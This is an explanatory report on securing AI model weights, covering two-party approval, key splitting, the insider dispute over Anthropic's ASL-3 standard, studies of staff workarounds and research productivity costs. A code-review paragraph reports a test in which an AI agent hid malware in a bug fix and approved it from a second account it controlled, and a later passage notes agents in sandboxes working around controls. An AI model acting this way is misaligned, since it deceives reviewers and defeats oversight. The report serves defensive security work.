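Most approval systems are ordinary software. A server receives the request, checks the policy, forwards the request to the approver and issues a temporary credential if they agree. Such a system is fast and easy to change, but enforcement depends on the server's security. An administrator who can issue credentials directly or edit the policy can bypass approval.

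The company can remove this weakness by encrypting the weights and dividing the key into shares, so that no single person or server can decrypt the weights. The SL5 draft accepts either method.

In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, *n* people each hold one share and any *k* of them can rebuild the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. The following 2-of-3 example uses a tiny key, 13, and does all arithmetic modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17.

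1. The system picks a random slope, say 6, and forms the line *f(x) = 13 + 6x*. The key is the value at *x* = 0.
2. It gives *f(1)* = 2 to the first person, *f(2)* = 8 to the second and *f(3)* = 14 to the third, then deletes the key and the slope.
3. Later, the first and third people combine their shares. The slope is (14 − 2) ÷ (3 − 1) = 6, so the key is 2 − 6 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17.

The first person knows only that the line passes through (1, 2). Each of the 17 possible keys corresponds to exactly one line through that point, so a single share gives no information about the key. Real keys are numbers with dozens of digits. To require *k* people, the system uses a curve that *k* points determine.

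The choice of *k* and *n* affects both security and convenience. The table uses invented probabilities. It assumes that each holder is unreachable 20% of the time, that an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any given share, and that all these events are independent.

| Scheme | Chance that enough holders are reachable | Chance that an attacker gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 64% | 1 in 10,000 |
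| 2 of 3 | 90% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 10 in 10,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.1 in 10,000 |

On these assumptions, a 3-of-5 scheme is safer and more convenient than requiring two particular people. But a plain scheme treats all holders alike, so it wouldn't enforce the draft's rule about custodians. To enforce that rule, the company could first divide the key into two parts, both of them necessary, and give one part only to custodians.

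Split keys protect stored weights better than weights in use. Once the holders combine their shares, the complete key exists in a machine's memory, and whoever controls that machine can keep the key and use it again without approval. A company would therefore want to combine the shares only inside a hardware enclave running approved code. Splitting the key also doesn't help the holders judge whether a request is legitimate.

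### How careless approval weakens the rule

A simple model shows how much depends on that judgement. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker controls any given employee's account, and let *r* be the chance that an honest approver passes a bad request. The attacker needs the requester's account, with probability *p*. After that, either the approver's account is also compromised, again with probability *p*, or the approver is honest and makes a mistake, with probability *(1 − p)r*. The chance of success is

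*p(p + (1 − p)r)*.

With *p* = 0.01 and perfectly careful approvers (*r* = 0), this is 0.0001, a hundredth of the risk without a second person. If approvers pass half of all bad requests (*r* = 0.5), it rises to about 0.005, so the second person only halves the risk. Even at *r* = 0.1, it is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for perfectly careful approvers. Careless approval becomes a bigger danger than a compromised approver when *r* exceeds about 1%, and few organisations could be confident that their approvers are that careful. Approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes after many harmless requests, raises *r*.

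The information an approver gets also affects *r*. A thief using a stolen account can write "checking a corrupted checkpoint" just as an engineer would, so an approver who sees only the justification can hardly tell them apart. Calling the requester would expose many stolen accounts but not a dishonest employee. To judge an employee's request, the approver has to look at the code and ask whether the task really needs the weights.

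The same formula covers dishonest employees if *p* includes them, but it assumes that the two people are compromised independently. They may be friends, or the same malware may have infected both their laptops. If a compromised requester has a 20% chance of being matched with a compromised approver, the attacker's overall chance is at least 0.002, twenty times the figure under independence, however careful the honest approvers are.

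Letting requesters choose their approver is even worse. If each of a requester's 49 colleagues has a 0.01 probability of being compromised, there is a 39% chance that at least one is. The attacker's overall chance of success is then 0.0039, even if honest approvers never make a mistake. This assumes the attacker knows which accounts are compromised, as an attacker who had broken into several would. Across all 50 employees, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 9%.

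Choosing the approver at random brings the figure back down to 0.0001. The system must also stop a requester from taking a rejected request to another approver. If *r* = 0.1, an attacker who can try five honest approvers has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval.

Adding a third person should greatly reduce the attacker's chance of success. With two randomly chosen approvers who each pass a tenth of bad requests, that chance falls from 0.0011 to 0.00012, nearly as low as with one perfect approver. This holds only if the two approvers make their mistakes independently.

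### Evidence on how well approvers check

No AI company appears to have published how many access requests its approvers reject, or the results of testing them with fake requests. Most evidence from elsewhere comes from failures, which show how approval can go wrong but not how often.

Approvers can all make the same mistake, as happened at Citibank in August 2020. The bank meant to send an interest payment of about $8 million to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had to approve the payment. The software needed three settings to keep the loan's principal from going out, but all three people believed one was enough, and a fourth with the same training might well have believed it too.

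The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons addresses this problem by requiring that both people be authorised and that each be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The rule still depends on people carrying out their checks. In August 2007, an Air Force crew in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, believing the warheads were dummies. Several people skipped the inspections that would have revealed the error, and the bomber flew to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone realised the warheads were missing.

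Code review has a newer weakness, since an account doesn't always correspond to a person. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent tried to add malware to a public software project. The agent hid the malware inside a genuine bug fix, submitted it from one account, and approved it from a second account it controlled. A company's internal accounts are much harder to create than accounts on a public website, but many now belong to agents or are used by them. Requiring the approver to touch a physical key is a good defence if each touch approves one specific request rather than starting a session that an agent can use.

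AI models may also be useful as approvers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported tests of a Claude model that looks for harmful actions by the company's coding agents. It caught 91% of 187 staged attacks designed to be subtle, and 98% to 100% of those in three smaller sets. If it also caught 91% of malicious requests for weights, *r* would be 0.09 and the attacker's chance about 0.001.

Results may well be worse in an approval system. None of the tests involved human requests for access, and Anthropic calls the evaluation an early pilot. Real attackers also adapt. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Every false alarm in an approval system would also hold up someone's work. In real use, the model flagged roughly 10,000 cases a week,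 most of which other models filtered or summarised before a researcher looked at a few.

### Emergencies and automated jobs

If a training run fails overnight and the only approver is asleep, a strict two-person rule can leave thousands of chips idle. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of such delays where safety requires an immediate response. A common solution is "break-glass" access, which lets one person in at once, alerts the security team and requires a review afterwards. But an attacker can also claim an emergency, and the review comes too late if the weights have already been stolen. Keeping a second approver on call costs more but avoids this problem.

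A company can also exempt actions that restrict access from the two-person rule. One person should be able to stop a job, cut a network connection or revoke a permission, because the worst result is lost work. Two people should still have to approve opening access or restoring it afterwards.

Exceptions to security controls exist in practice. In 2024 OpenAI said that allowing exceptions, with other controls to compensate, was vital in some cases. A year later, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Neither company said how many exceptions there were or whether any applied to two-party approval.

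Automated jobs need a different arrangement because programs load weights far more often than people do. Machines in a large training run fail and restart at all hours, and each restart reads a checkpoint, so no one could approve every load. Instead, two people can approve a program once, and a key server can use attestation, as described earlier, to release the key only to machines running that exact program.

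The approval should name the checkpoints the job may read and the places it may write to, and should last only as long as the job. Without these limits, the job's account holds a standing privilege that an intruder can use. The request should also state whether AI agents will take part, since the approver may otherwise assume that only a person will use the permission.

### The dispute over insiders in ASL-3

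The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May 2025 narrowed the ASL-3 standard about a week before the company activated it. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Anyone entitled to make a request through the two-party system seems to fit that definition, so the standard does not cover risks from the employees whose requests the system is meant to check.

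Critics on an online forum for AI safety objected within days that the policy didn't explain which systems "process" weights, and that the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. Hackers commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so the critics also doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against organised criminals, who remained in scope, if it wasn't protected against its own employees. The timing made them suspect that Anthropic had not met the old standard, though they acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too costly to keep.

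Anthropic called the change minor. The critics say the company argued that theft of weights contributes little to the dangers ASL-3 addresses, such as an amateur using a model to help make a biological weapon. They replied that a stolen model could spread widely, and that theft would matter much more once models could speed up AI research.

The objection about hacked accounts is the strongest of these, because a control that stops a dishonest employee will often stop a hacker using that employee's account. Two-party approval works against both, but better against the hacker, because a hacker in another country can't touch the employee's security key or answer a colleague's call. Anthropic may have excluded insiders because it couldn't vouch for its controls against someone who knows their gaps or can persuade a colleague to approve a request.

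The argument resumed when Microsoft began to offer Anthropic's models from its data centres, as Amazon and Google already did. One critic argued that these companies' executives could order staff to extract the weights from machines in their own buildings, and that Anthropic therefore could not keep its promise to withstand corporate spies. An Anthropic security manager answered that ASL-3 protections applied to every cloud environment. A second employee said the scenario was out of scope because of the exclusion for insiders. The critic thought this stretched the word "insider" to cover perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected 50 to 100, though both figures were guesses.

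The second employee then said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and didn't know why the policy referred to systems that process them. He thought the policy still covered attacks by cloud staff who could touch the machines but had no authorisation. He believed that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he didn't know all the details, and he promised to argue for clearer wording. His reading excludes fewer people, which makes the policy's promise harder to keep because current AI chips are still vulnerable to physical attacks. Another participant replied that Amazon's servers give its staff no way to reach customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Nobody produced evidence about the specific machines that run Anthropic's models.

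Anthropic kept the same definition in February 2026, so the wording is no clearer. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* seems to contradict this by describing protection against insiders as a requirement of the policy's new version. The likely explanation is that the new policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic commits to regardless of its competitors, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes. GovAI places ASL-3 protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons among the firm commitments, but Anthropic's description of ASL-3 still leaves those insiders out.

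## How technical staff work around controls that slow them

Two-party approval and the other controls described so far protect the weights only if staff use them as intended, and busy staff often work around them. A workaround is an unofficial way of getting work done that avoids a security control, such as borrowing a colleague's login when the help desk hasn't yet set up an account for the borrower. The person usually means no harm, but an attacker can use the same gap.

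Researchers in usable security, the study of how people cope with security at work, have examined workarounds since the 1990s. None of their published studies appears to cover staff at a frontier AI company. Most of the evidence comes from offices and hospitals, with less from scientists.

### Why people break rules they agree with

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) used a web questionnaire about passwords to challenge the view, then common in security departments, that careless users were to blame. They received 139 responses, about half from one technology company, then interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank.

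Many users blamed the rules for their workarounds. When they had to change passwords often, they chose simple ones or wrote them down. The technology company required individual passwords for group work, which its staff saw as senseless. According to Adams and Sasse, each workaround lowered people's respect for security in general. Security departments took the workarounds as proof of carelessness and made the rules stricter, which demanded more effort and led to more workarounds. Staff at the construction firm, who could see the threats for themselves, took excellent care of their own passwords.

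Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort of complying against the benefits to themselves and to the company. The researchers concluded that people comply only up to a point, as if they had a fixed budget of effort for security.

If staff will tolerate only a limited amount of security work, adding a useful control can weaken a more important one. Suppose a researcher will accept 20 minutes of security work a day, and signing in and requesting approvals already take 15. A new form for exporting files adds another ten. The researcher is now five minutes over the limit and will skip something, probably whatever is easiest to skip, which may matter more than the form.

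Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that ignoring security advice can be the sensible choice. The paper is an economic analysis, not a study of users. If an attack hits 1% of people each year and takes each victim ten hours to deal with, advice that prevents it completely saves the average person six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than it saves. Herley estimated that if people spent a minute a day checking web addresses for fraud, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from such fraud. Banks also covered most of those losses, so users had little to gain from the effort.

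The calculation looks different for model weights because a single theft can be very expensive. Suppose 1,000 researchers each lose ten minutes a day to controls, 250 days a year. At $200 an hour, this costs about $8.3 million a year. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the controls break even when they reduce the yearly chance of theft by about 0.83 percentage points. But each researcher loses about 42 hours a year and would bear almost none of the billion-dollar loss, so a control that is worthwhile for the company may not be worthwhile for the people who have to use it.

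### Unofficial security in a large company

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews of about 50 minutes each with 118 employees of a multinational company in the US and UK. The interviewers asked about security policies in general and didn't encourage employees to admit breaking them.

| What employees reported | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Taking active steps to protect information | 108 |
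| Security had blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the rules made their work slower | 47 |
| Using unofficial methods when security blocked a task | 43 |
| Devising their own solutions because IT support was slow | 38 |
| Staff using colleagues' accounts to get access quickly | 13 |
| Keeping local copies of files because of connection problems | 12 |
| Feeling that nobody acted on the security concerns they raised | 8 |

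Most of these people cared about security. When they couldn't follow the official rule, they often invented a substitute, which Kirlappos and colleagues call shadow security. One employee moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, apparently unaware that someone could recover them. Another described a new team member who used other people's logins because his own access took about four months to arrive, by which time he was about to leave.

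Team managers often knew about the workarounds and accepted them because they too put getting the work done first. Staff asked their managers for security advice, but the three managers in the study had received no security training.

The counts don't show how common each behaviour is in companies generally. The participants answered an advertisement in a staff newsletter, so people with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer. Others may have kept quiet about breaking rules.

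Bartsch and Sasse (2012) also studied 118 people at a multinational company in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, and *Comply or die is dead* covers 126 employees' reasons for breaking rules. Because both papers probably draw on much the same interviews, they add less evidence than they seem to. Sasse also co-wrote every study discussed so far except Herley's, so agreement among those studies is less persuasive than agreement between separate research groups would be.

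### Clinicians who bypass logins

Koppel, Smith and colleagues found similar behaviour in hospitals. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, they interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, along with 19 security and IT specialists. They found that workarounds were normal, that most workplaces didn't notice them, and that staff often taught them to newcomers as correct practice.

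One clinic's dictation system logged doctors out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. A doctor estimated that this used up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. Elsewhere, clinicians left their sessions open for the next person as a courtesy. Doctors have ordered drugs for the wrong patient because they didn't realise an open session showed someone else's record.

A badly designed safeguard can also create a danger. For some patients, one system wouldn't let clinicians log out until they had ordered a blood thinner, even if the patient was already taking one. The clinicians ordered a second dose, which could have killed the patient, and then logged in again to cancel it.

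Koppel and colleagues collected examples but did not measure how often they occurred. *73 Percent of Medical Professionals Share Passwords for EHR Access* (Monica, 2017) reports a survey by Hassidim and colleagues of 299 medical staff and students. Nearly three-quarters had used someone else's password to open patient records, though some of the students may have had no account of their own.

Asking staff directly doesn't always reveal workarounds. In a Dutch hospital described in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most interviewees denied sharing logins, but five support team members said it happened. Staff may stay quiet partly because they fear blame. Nurses in *I know I shouldn't but …* felt that managers tacitly expected them to break certain rules but would not support them if something went wrong.

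### Scientists and users of secure data environments

Getting into a secure data environment can be slow. *ReLEAF* (2026), a proposal for sharing sensitive data, cites an estimate that researchers in a cross-European study could expect to wait about six months for permission and another six for the data. They also have to plan their analysis before seeing the data. *ReLEAF* argues that, despite these requirements, the environments still rely too heavily on researchers being trustworthy. It proposes letting known researchers start sooner, with less scrutiny of their plans and more checks on their results.

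*Beyond the Office Walls* (Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub, 2024), a study of remote workers, suggests when researchers might break security rules, though long waits don't prove that they do. It draws on interviews with 20 people from various industries, 11 of them fully remote. These workers compared their employer's rules with their own ideas about what was secure, and the closer the two were, the more likely they were to comply. Otherwise they might ignore a rule or replace it with their own practice. AI researchers probably have firm opinions about which models are worth stealing, so they may be quick to dismiss a rule that protects a model they consider unimportant.

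People who run secure environments for scientists already plan for users to work around controls. In *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019), Arenas, Atkins and colleagues use the term "workaround breach" for cases where well-meaning researchers get around security to make their work easier, for example by copying a dataset to a personal device. They expect such breaches because many of their users have the technical skill to carry them out. They also warn that treating data as more sensitive than it is can make it less safe, because researchers then look for ways around the restrictions. These are the judgements of experienced designers, mainly from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, and the paper gives no figures for how often workarounds happen.

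The study whose participants most resemble AI researchers took place at NIST. In *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014) asked 23 employees to record every sign-in for a day, then interviewed 22 of them. Sixteen of the 23 were researchers, mostly in computer science. The 23 employees recorded 528 sign-ins, an average of 23 each, and had problems with about 9% of them. Several had expected to record more, which suggests the interruptions bothered them more than the number alone would explain.

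Some participants used password managers or saved up tasks that needed the same login. Others avoided the secured systems by working from home less often or refusing an official laptop because its encryption required an extra login. Those without laptops were out of reach on business trips, and colleagues sometimes waited days for a reply. Participants also said they had dropped new ideas because of "the battle with security" that these would require. Avoidance like this breaks no rule, so a security team that looks only for violations will miss it. *Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014), the full report on the project, adds that participants valued security and thought their coping methods did not harm it.

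### How far this carries over to AI companies

The mechanism probably applies to AI researchers too. Their employers judge them mainly on results, so a control that delays results gives them a reason to avoid it. The numbers don't apply to them, because they come from volunteers, describe older technology and mostly concern passwords.

AI researchers may find workarounds more easily than office staff or nurses. They write software, so one person can automate a workaround and share it with a whole team. They also have AI agents, which can find workarounds by themselves, as the agents in OpenAI's sandboxes did. An agent told to finish an experiment may work around a control without the researcher asking it to.

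Other differences suggest that AI researchers will use fewer workarounds. Experiments are rarely as urgent as medical treatment, so researchers have less excuse than clinicians to bypass controls. Many of them probably also understand what a thief could do with the weights, and the staff at the construction firm behaved well when they could see the threat. The strongest weight controls are much harder to get around than a password rule, because sharing a password takes seconds, but nobody can share permission to run unsigned code in a weight enclave. When a control is this strong, staff are more likely to get around it through exceptions, spare copies and the choice of model than to defeat it directly.

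### What workarounds could do to weight controls

The table applies the findings to the controls in earlier sections. Its entries are inferred from other workplaces, not from what AI companies have observed.

| What slows people down | Workaround it encourages | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent sign-ins or slow account creation | Several people or agents share one open session | The log attributes everyone's actions to one person |
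| Asking for the same access every week | A standing exception | A thief can use a stolen account at any hour |
| Slow loading or a tight egress limit | Copies kept in less protected storage | The limit no longer covers every copy |
| Too many requests to approve | Automatic approval | Nobody judges whether a request makes sense |
| Slow code review or a restrictive interface | Work moves to a less protected model | The weights stay safe, but the experiment may answer a different question |

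A few exceptions can undo most of the benefit of time-limited access. Suppose 50 engineers each have access to the weights for only four hours a week. Their accounts are open to misuse for a total of 200 hours a week. If five of them get permanent access, those five accounts alone are open for 840 hours, and the total rises to 1,020, about five times what it was.

An egress limit that would make stealing the weights take 116 days doesn't help if someone has left an extra copy on a server with an ordinary fast connection, because a thief can take that copy in minutes.

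Widespread rule-breaking also makes signs of an attack harder to detect, as Kirlappos and colleagues note. If engineers often share sessions, for example, a session that suddenly shows two people's activity looks normal.

Moving work to a weaker model is a special case because it can be what the company wants. Researchers lose little by debugging code on a small open-weight model, but they lose more if they study a weak model only because getting access to the strong one is too much trouble. The security team would then see fewer requests for the protected weights and might conclude that the control was working well.

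### What AI companies have disclosed

In 2025, Anthropic set out to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. It also planned to measure better whether staff resolved exceptions on time, and wanted to find and treat risks sooner after they appeared. These aims don't show that employees were evading controls, because an exception is usually something the company has approved and a bypass may be a technical gap that nobody uses.

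Thiergart said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, much like the local copies that Kirlappos and colleagues found. The automatic approvals by users of Anthropic's coding agent may be within the rules, but they suggest that technical staff readily stop checking when requests are frequent.

### Remedies and how well anyone has tested them

Researchers have proposed many remedies but tested few of them. Kirlappos and colleagues were still arranging to try theirs when they published.

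The most promising remedy is to make the secure route quicker than the insecure one. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) argues that people are much more likely to act securely when that is the default and acting insecurely takes more time or effort. Shared inference servers already work this way, since researchers who use them don't have to host a model themselves. Steves and colleagues recommend single sign-on, which replaces separate logins with one. Their participants preferred it, though the study didn't test it.

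Making a control convenient may not be enough to get staff to use it properly. *Locked the Car, Why Not the Computer*, a hospital study, found smartcards still attached to 20% of unoccupied computers. It attributes this mostly to poor awareness and recommends better training. Training can help people who don't know about a risk, but it won't help a researcher whose access arrives four months late.

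Companies can also test a control with its users before the need is urgent. The online post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, addressed to a company's chief information security officer, uses secure access to weights as an example. The security team builds a simple version, and a few engineers try it and complain. The engineers then return to their old method while the team improves the new one. The post argues that waiting until security becomes urgent would hurt productivity much more, because the company would have to force engineers to use whatever it could build quickly. The old method still exposes the weights during the pilot, so this works only if the company starts early. Nobody has published results from such a pilot.

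A company can count exceptions to find where a control doesn't fit the work. The count alone is a poor measure of exposure, because one permanent exception can expose the weights for longer than 40 four-hour ones in the same week. A more useful record would include the reason for each exception, how long it has been open, and how many hours of access it adds. If 30 engineers ask for an exception to read the same error log, for example, the interface should probably provide that log.

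A fall in requests isn't always good news, because people may have given up asking. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a lack of complaints doesn't show that security is working as planned. They recommend measuring how a control affects people's work after it is introduced and involving users in redesigning it. Koppel and colleagues say that access logs aren't enough to explain workarounds, and that investigators need to watch people work and talk to them.

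Staff will talk openly about workarounds only if doing so doesn't get them into trouble. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory encourages hospitals to report workarounds, including those that prevented harm, because the reports can help improve the system. An AI company could do the same, but it would have to remove any reported unprotected copy of the weights immediately, even if the design fault that led to it takes months to fix. It would also need to investigate what happened to the copy, because a spy could describe a theft as a workaround.

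Some organisations build an official workaround into the system. Bartsch (2012), in *Policy Override in Practice*, describes software that let employees at a medium-sized company override access rules in a controlled way. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, several hospital emergency departments required a pharmacist to authorise certain drugs, and the wait harmed patients. The departments then allowed an override in emergencies and kept the pharmacist's review for other cases.

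### When friction is intended

Security staff could object that access to weights is supposed to be inconvenient, and some usable-security researchers partly agree. Arenas and colleagues recommend putting obstacles in the way of unwanted behaviour, even if a skilled user could get past them. An obstacle can stop someone from copying data out of habit, and anyone who gets around it would struggle to claim they did so by accident. Bartsch accepts that strict limits on access are appropriate in highly sensitive settings.

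Overrides are therefore a poor model for raw weight access. In an emergency department, waiting can kill a patient, and a pharmacist can often correct an unnecessary override later. Waiting for access to weights usually wastes only time and money, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. Overrides make more sense for changes the company can easily reverse, such as trying a new editor on a computer that can't reach the weights.

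The objection is much weaker for everyday research. If engineers export weights five times a week, a ten-minute check on each export adds 50 minutes of waiting. For the 10,000 daily jobs in the earlier example, the same check adds almost 1,700 hours of waiting a day and gives every researcher a reason to look for a workaround. Because staff will tolerate only so much delay, the company would do better to reserve the slow checks for exports and let software clear routine jobs in seconds.

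## What restricted access costs in research speed

A delay that barely affects a long experiment can severely slow a short one. Anthropic spent part of 2026 building environments to test how strict security would affect its productivity, but no frontier company appears to have published a figure for the effect. A rough model can still show where most of the time would be lost.

### How a review changes one experiment

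When a researcher has to submit code for approval, the time from an idea to a result is

*cycle time = writing + waiting + running + output checking*.

Suppose that approval takes four hours and, for the moment, that writing and output checking take no time.

| Experiment | Running time | With a four-hour review | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a probe | 10 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes | 25 times as long |
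| Standard evaluation | 2 hours | 6 hours | 3 times as long |
| Small fine-tuning run | 1 day | 1 day 4 hours | 17% longer |
| Large training run | 14 days | 14 days 4 hours | 1.2% longer |

The running times are only examples. The first row is less extreme if the cycle includes time spent writing the code. If writing takes 20 minutes, the cycle grows from 30 minutes to four and a half hours, nine times as long.

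The small percentage for the large run understates the delay, because a large run usually comes after many quick experiments. Suppose a researcher needs 40 of them and designs each one after seeing the last result. At 30 minutes each, they take two and a half working days without review. With review, the researcher gets about two results a day and needs 20 working days. Reviewing the experiments therefore delays the start of the large run by three and a half weeks, while reviewing the large run adds only four hours.

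Coding errors make the wait longer. If they crash a third of approved jobs, the researcher needs an average of 1.5 submissions for each usable result, and the average wait rises from four hours to six. Testing the code on a small open-weight model first would catch many of these errors.

Real waits could be much longer or shorter than four hours. About half of the release requests in the health-data system described earlier took more than two days, while software can approve a routine job in seconds. Confidential computing can also slow the run itself. The 13% slowdown in one training test would add nearly two days to a 14-day run, far more than the four-hour wait.

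### Batching and parallel work

Researchers can spend less time waiting for approval by submitting experiments together. On one machine, 20 ten-minute experiments take 200 minutes. If reviewers can approve the whole batch in four hours, the total rises to 440 minutes, or 2.2 times as long. If each experiment had to wait for its own four-hour review before the next could begin, the work would take 25 times as long.

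Submitting several experiments for a single review works only if the researcher knows in advance which experiments to run. Suppose each result could point to any of three follow-ups. To complete three steps with a single review, the researcher has to submit 13 experiments: the first, its three possible successors, and the nine that could follow those. Only three of the 13 will be needed. The researcher avoids eight hours of waiting but uses more than four times the computing power and gives the reviewers ten extra experiments to read.

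Researchers can also work on something else while they wait, but this doesn't bring the result any sooner. In the example with 20 minutes of writing, each experiment then spends 250 minutes waiting and running. A researcher would need 13 or 14 experiments in progress to fill the day, and few people could keep track of that many.

### Anthropic's mock secure research environment

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of former entries in the company's safety roadmap, contains its plan for studying how much restricted access slows research. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic listed seven candidates for "moonshot" security research. It intended to start one to three projects by 1 April, each of which should answer its main open questions within six months.

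Three of the candidates would have tested designs like those in earlier sections:

- **A mock secure research environment.** Anthropic would imitate its main workflows on a very small scale under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and physical controls, and see what happened to productivity.
- **API-only access.** In this pilot, people would use APIs for all interaction with the company's models, including internal research and training, and would not touch raw weights.
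- **Confidential computing throughout.** Anthropic would study whether the technology could cover the whole life cycle of model development.

The other four concerned AI tools for security work, continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, detection of unusual activity, and protection for the company's most valuable algorithms.

By 2 April, Anthropic had chosen the mock environment and a method for proving which weights produced a given output. It did not choose the API pilot, which would have been the most direct test of an interface like Tinker inside a frontier company. The roadmap includes no later decision about that pilot.

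The first phase of the mock environment, due on 15 May, was an inventory of the necessary components with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that the people involved could harden the company's existing systems. Anthropic also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It didn't explain why, so the doubt could be about the time needed to build such networks as much as the productivity lost by using them.

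On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the project's substantive aims. It had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and explored which systems would take longest to adapt to working without outside connections. Most of the effort had gone into prototype environments, where it runs workloads to test how much productivity would be lost. It had largely left out the physical controls. It had begun to put controls from the inventory into production and planned to move inference systems into isolated environments soon.

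As of late November 2026, Anthropic's public roadmap included no figure for the productivity lost to restricted access. Anthropic shares an unredacted version with all its full-time employees, so a figure may exist inside the company.

Anthropic may still have its doubts from May despite the October plan. An inference system is probably the easiest part of a company to isolate, because it runs the same approved programs all day and its users only send prompts and receive answers. Researchers, by contrast, keep changing their code. Running a standard workload in an isolated environment shows how much longer the machines take, but finding out how long researchers wait and which ideas they give up would require them to do real research there.

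### The cost of hardening existing systems

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives more detail on the hardening work that delayed the project. The company-wide effort began in early April and took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

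If the 150 engineers spent two months each on this, the effort took 25 years of engineering time, not counting the researchers' time. Anthropic used it to reduce the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights, and to make its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. Most of that work only had to be done once, but the new restrictions cause delays every day. Anthropic hasn't said how much they have slowed research.

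Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company changed code review and related controls for ordinary software development "without significantly throttling dev velocity". He says it combines automated checks with AI reviewers and reserves human review for regulated or critical code. He also says the move from coding on laptops to coding on remote virtual machines was relatively painless. The virtual machines restrict AI agents' outgoing traffic to approved destinations.

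Clinton reports that the average engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. This doesn't show how much the controls slow work, because Claude now writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and output might have grown even faster without the controls. His claim also applies poorly to experiments on protected weights. A programmer whose change is waiting for review can often start on the next one, but a researcher may need an experiment's result to know what to do next.

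### Whether strong security is worth the delay

Some people think that AI companies can't stop the most capable states from stealing their models, or could do so only by slowing research too much. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, calls them "security doomers" and sets out their case before answering it in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He writes that no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a control that slowed research by 50%, or drove researchers to a rival, would be untenable.

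How long a company can keep its lead depends on how much security slows its research. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a rival that works at the same speed. If security halves the company's speed, the lead disappears in six months. If security slows it by 5%, the lead lasts five years. Theft could wipe out much of the lead at once, so a small, permanent slowdown may protect the company's position better than no slowdown.

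Brundage agrees that restricting access slows research but thinks companies should concentrate on protecting weights, because almost no uses of a model require direct access to them and their size makes limits on outgoing data useful. He expects many algorithmic secrets to be too costly to protect. He would also apply the strictest controls only to the few models that need them.

Brundage also expects restricted access to slow research less with practice. Single sign-on, for example, made logging in safer and easier. He wants governments and philanthropists to pay for open-source designs that let employees sample from and fine-tune models through a secure interface, so each company doesn't have to invent its own.

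This reply is convincing for inference and for much fine-tuning, as services like Tinker show. It is weaker for interpretability, new optimizers and debugging at full scale, which often need more than an interface offers. Brundage does not count how many uses need direct access, and the few that do may include some of a company's most important research.

Protecting algorithmic secrets is likely to slow research more than protecting weights does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a sharper conflict with productivity at their upper two levels. Their experts differed over whether to stress the need for such strong security or its expense, but they generally accepted both. Thiergart favours much stronger security but considers the extreme compartmentalisation of US government programmes too expensive for AI companies.

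According to RAND (2024), SL4 is the first level at which securing weights requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below. At SL5, security takes strong priority over keeping systems running, so staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical production failure. RAND called for more research on how to support working products at that level.

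RAND's experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some thought a company could impose them without seriously restricting legitimate work, and others expected them to harm that work severely. Both could be right, because the effect depends on how much data a team needs to send out.

### The case for early prototypes

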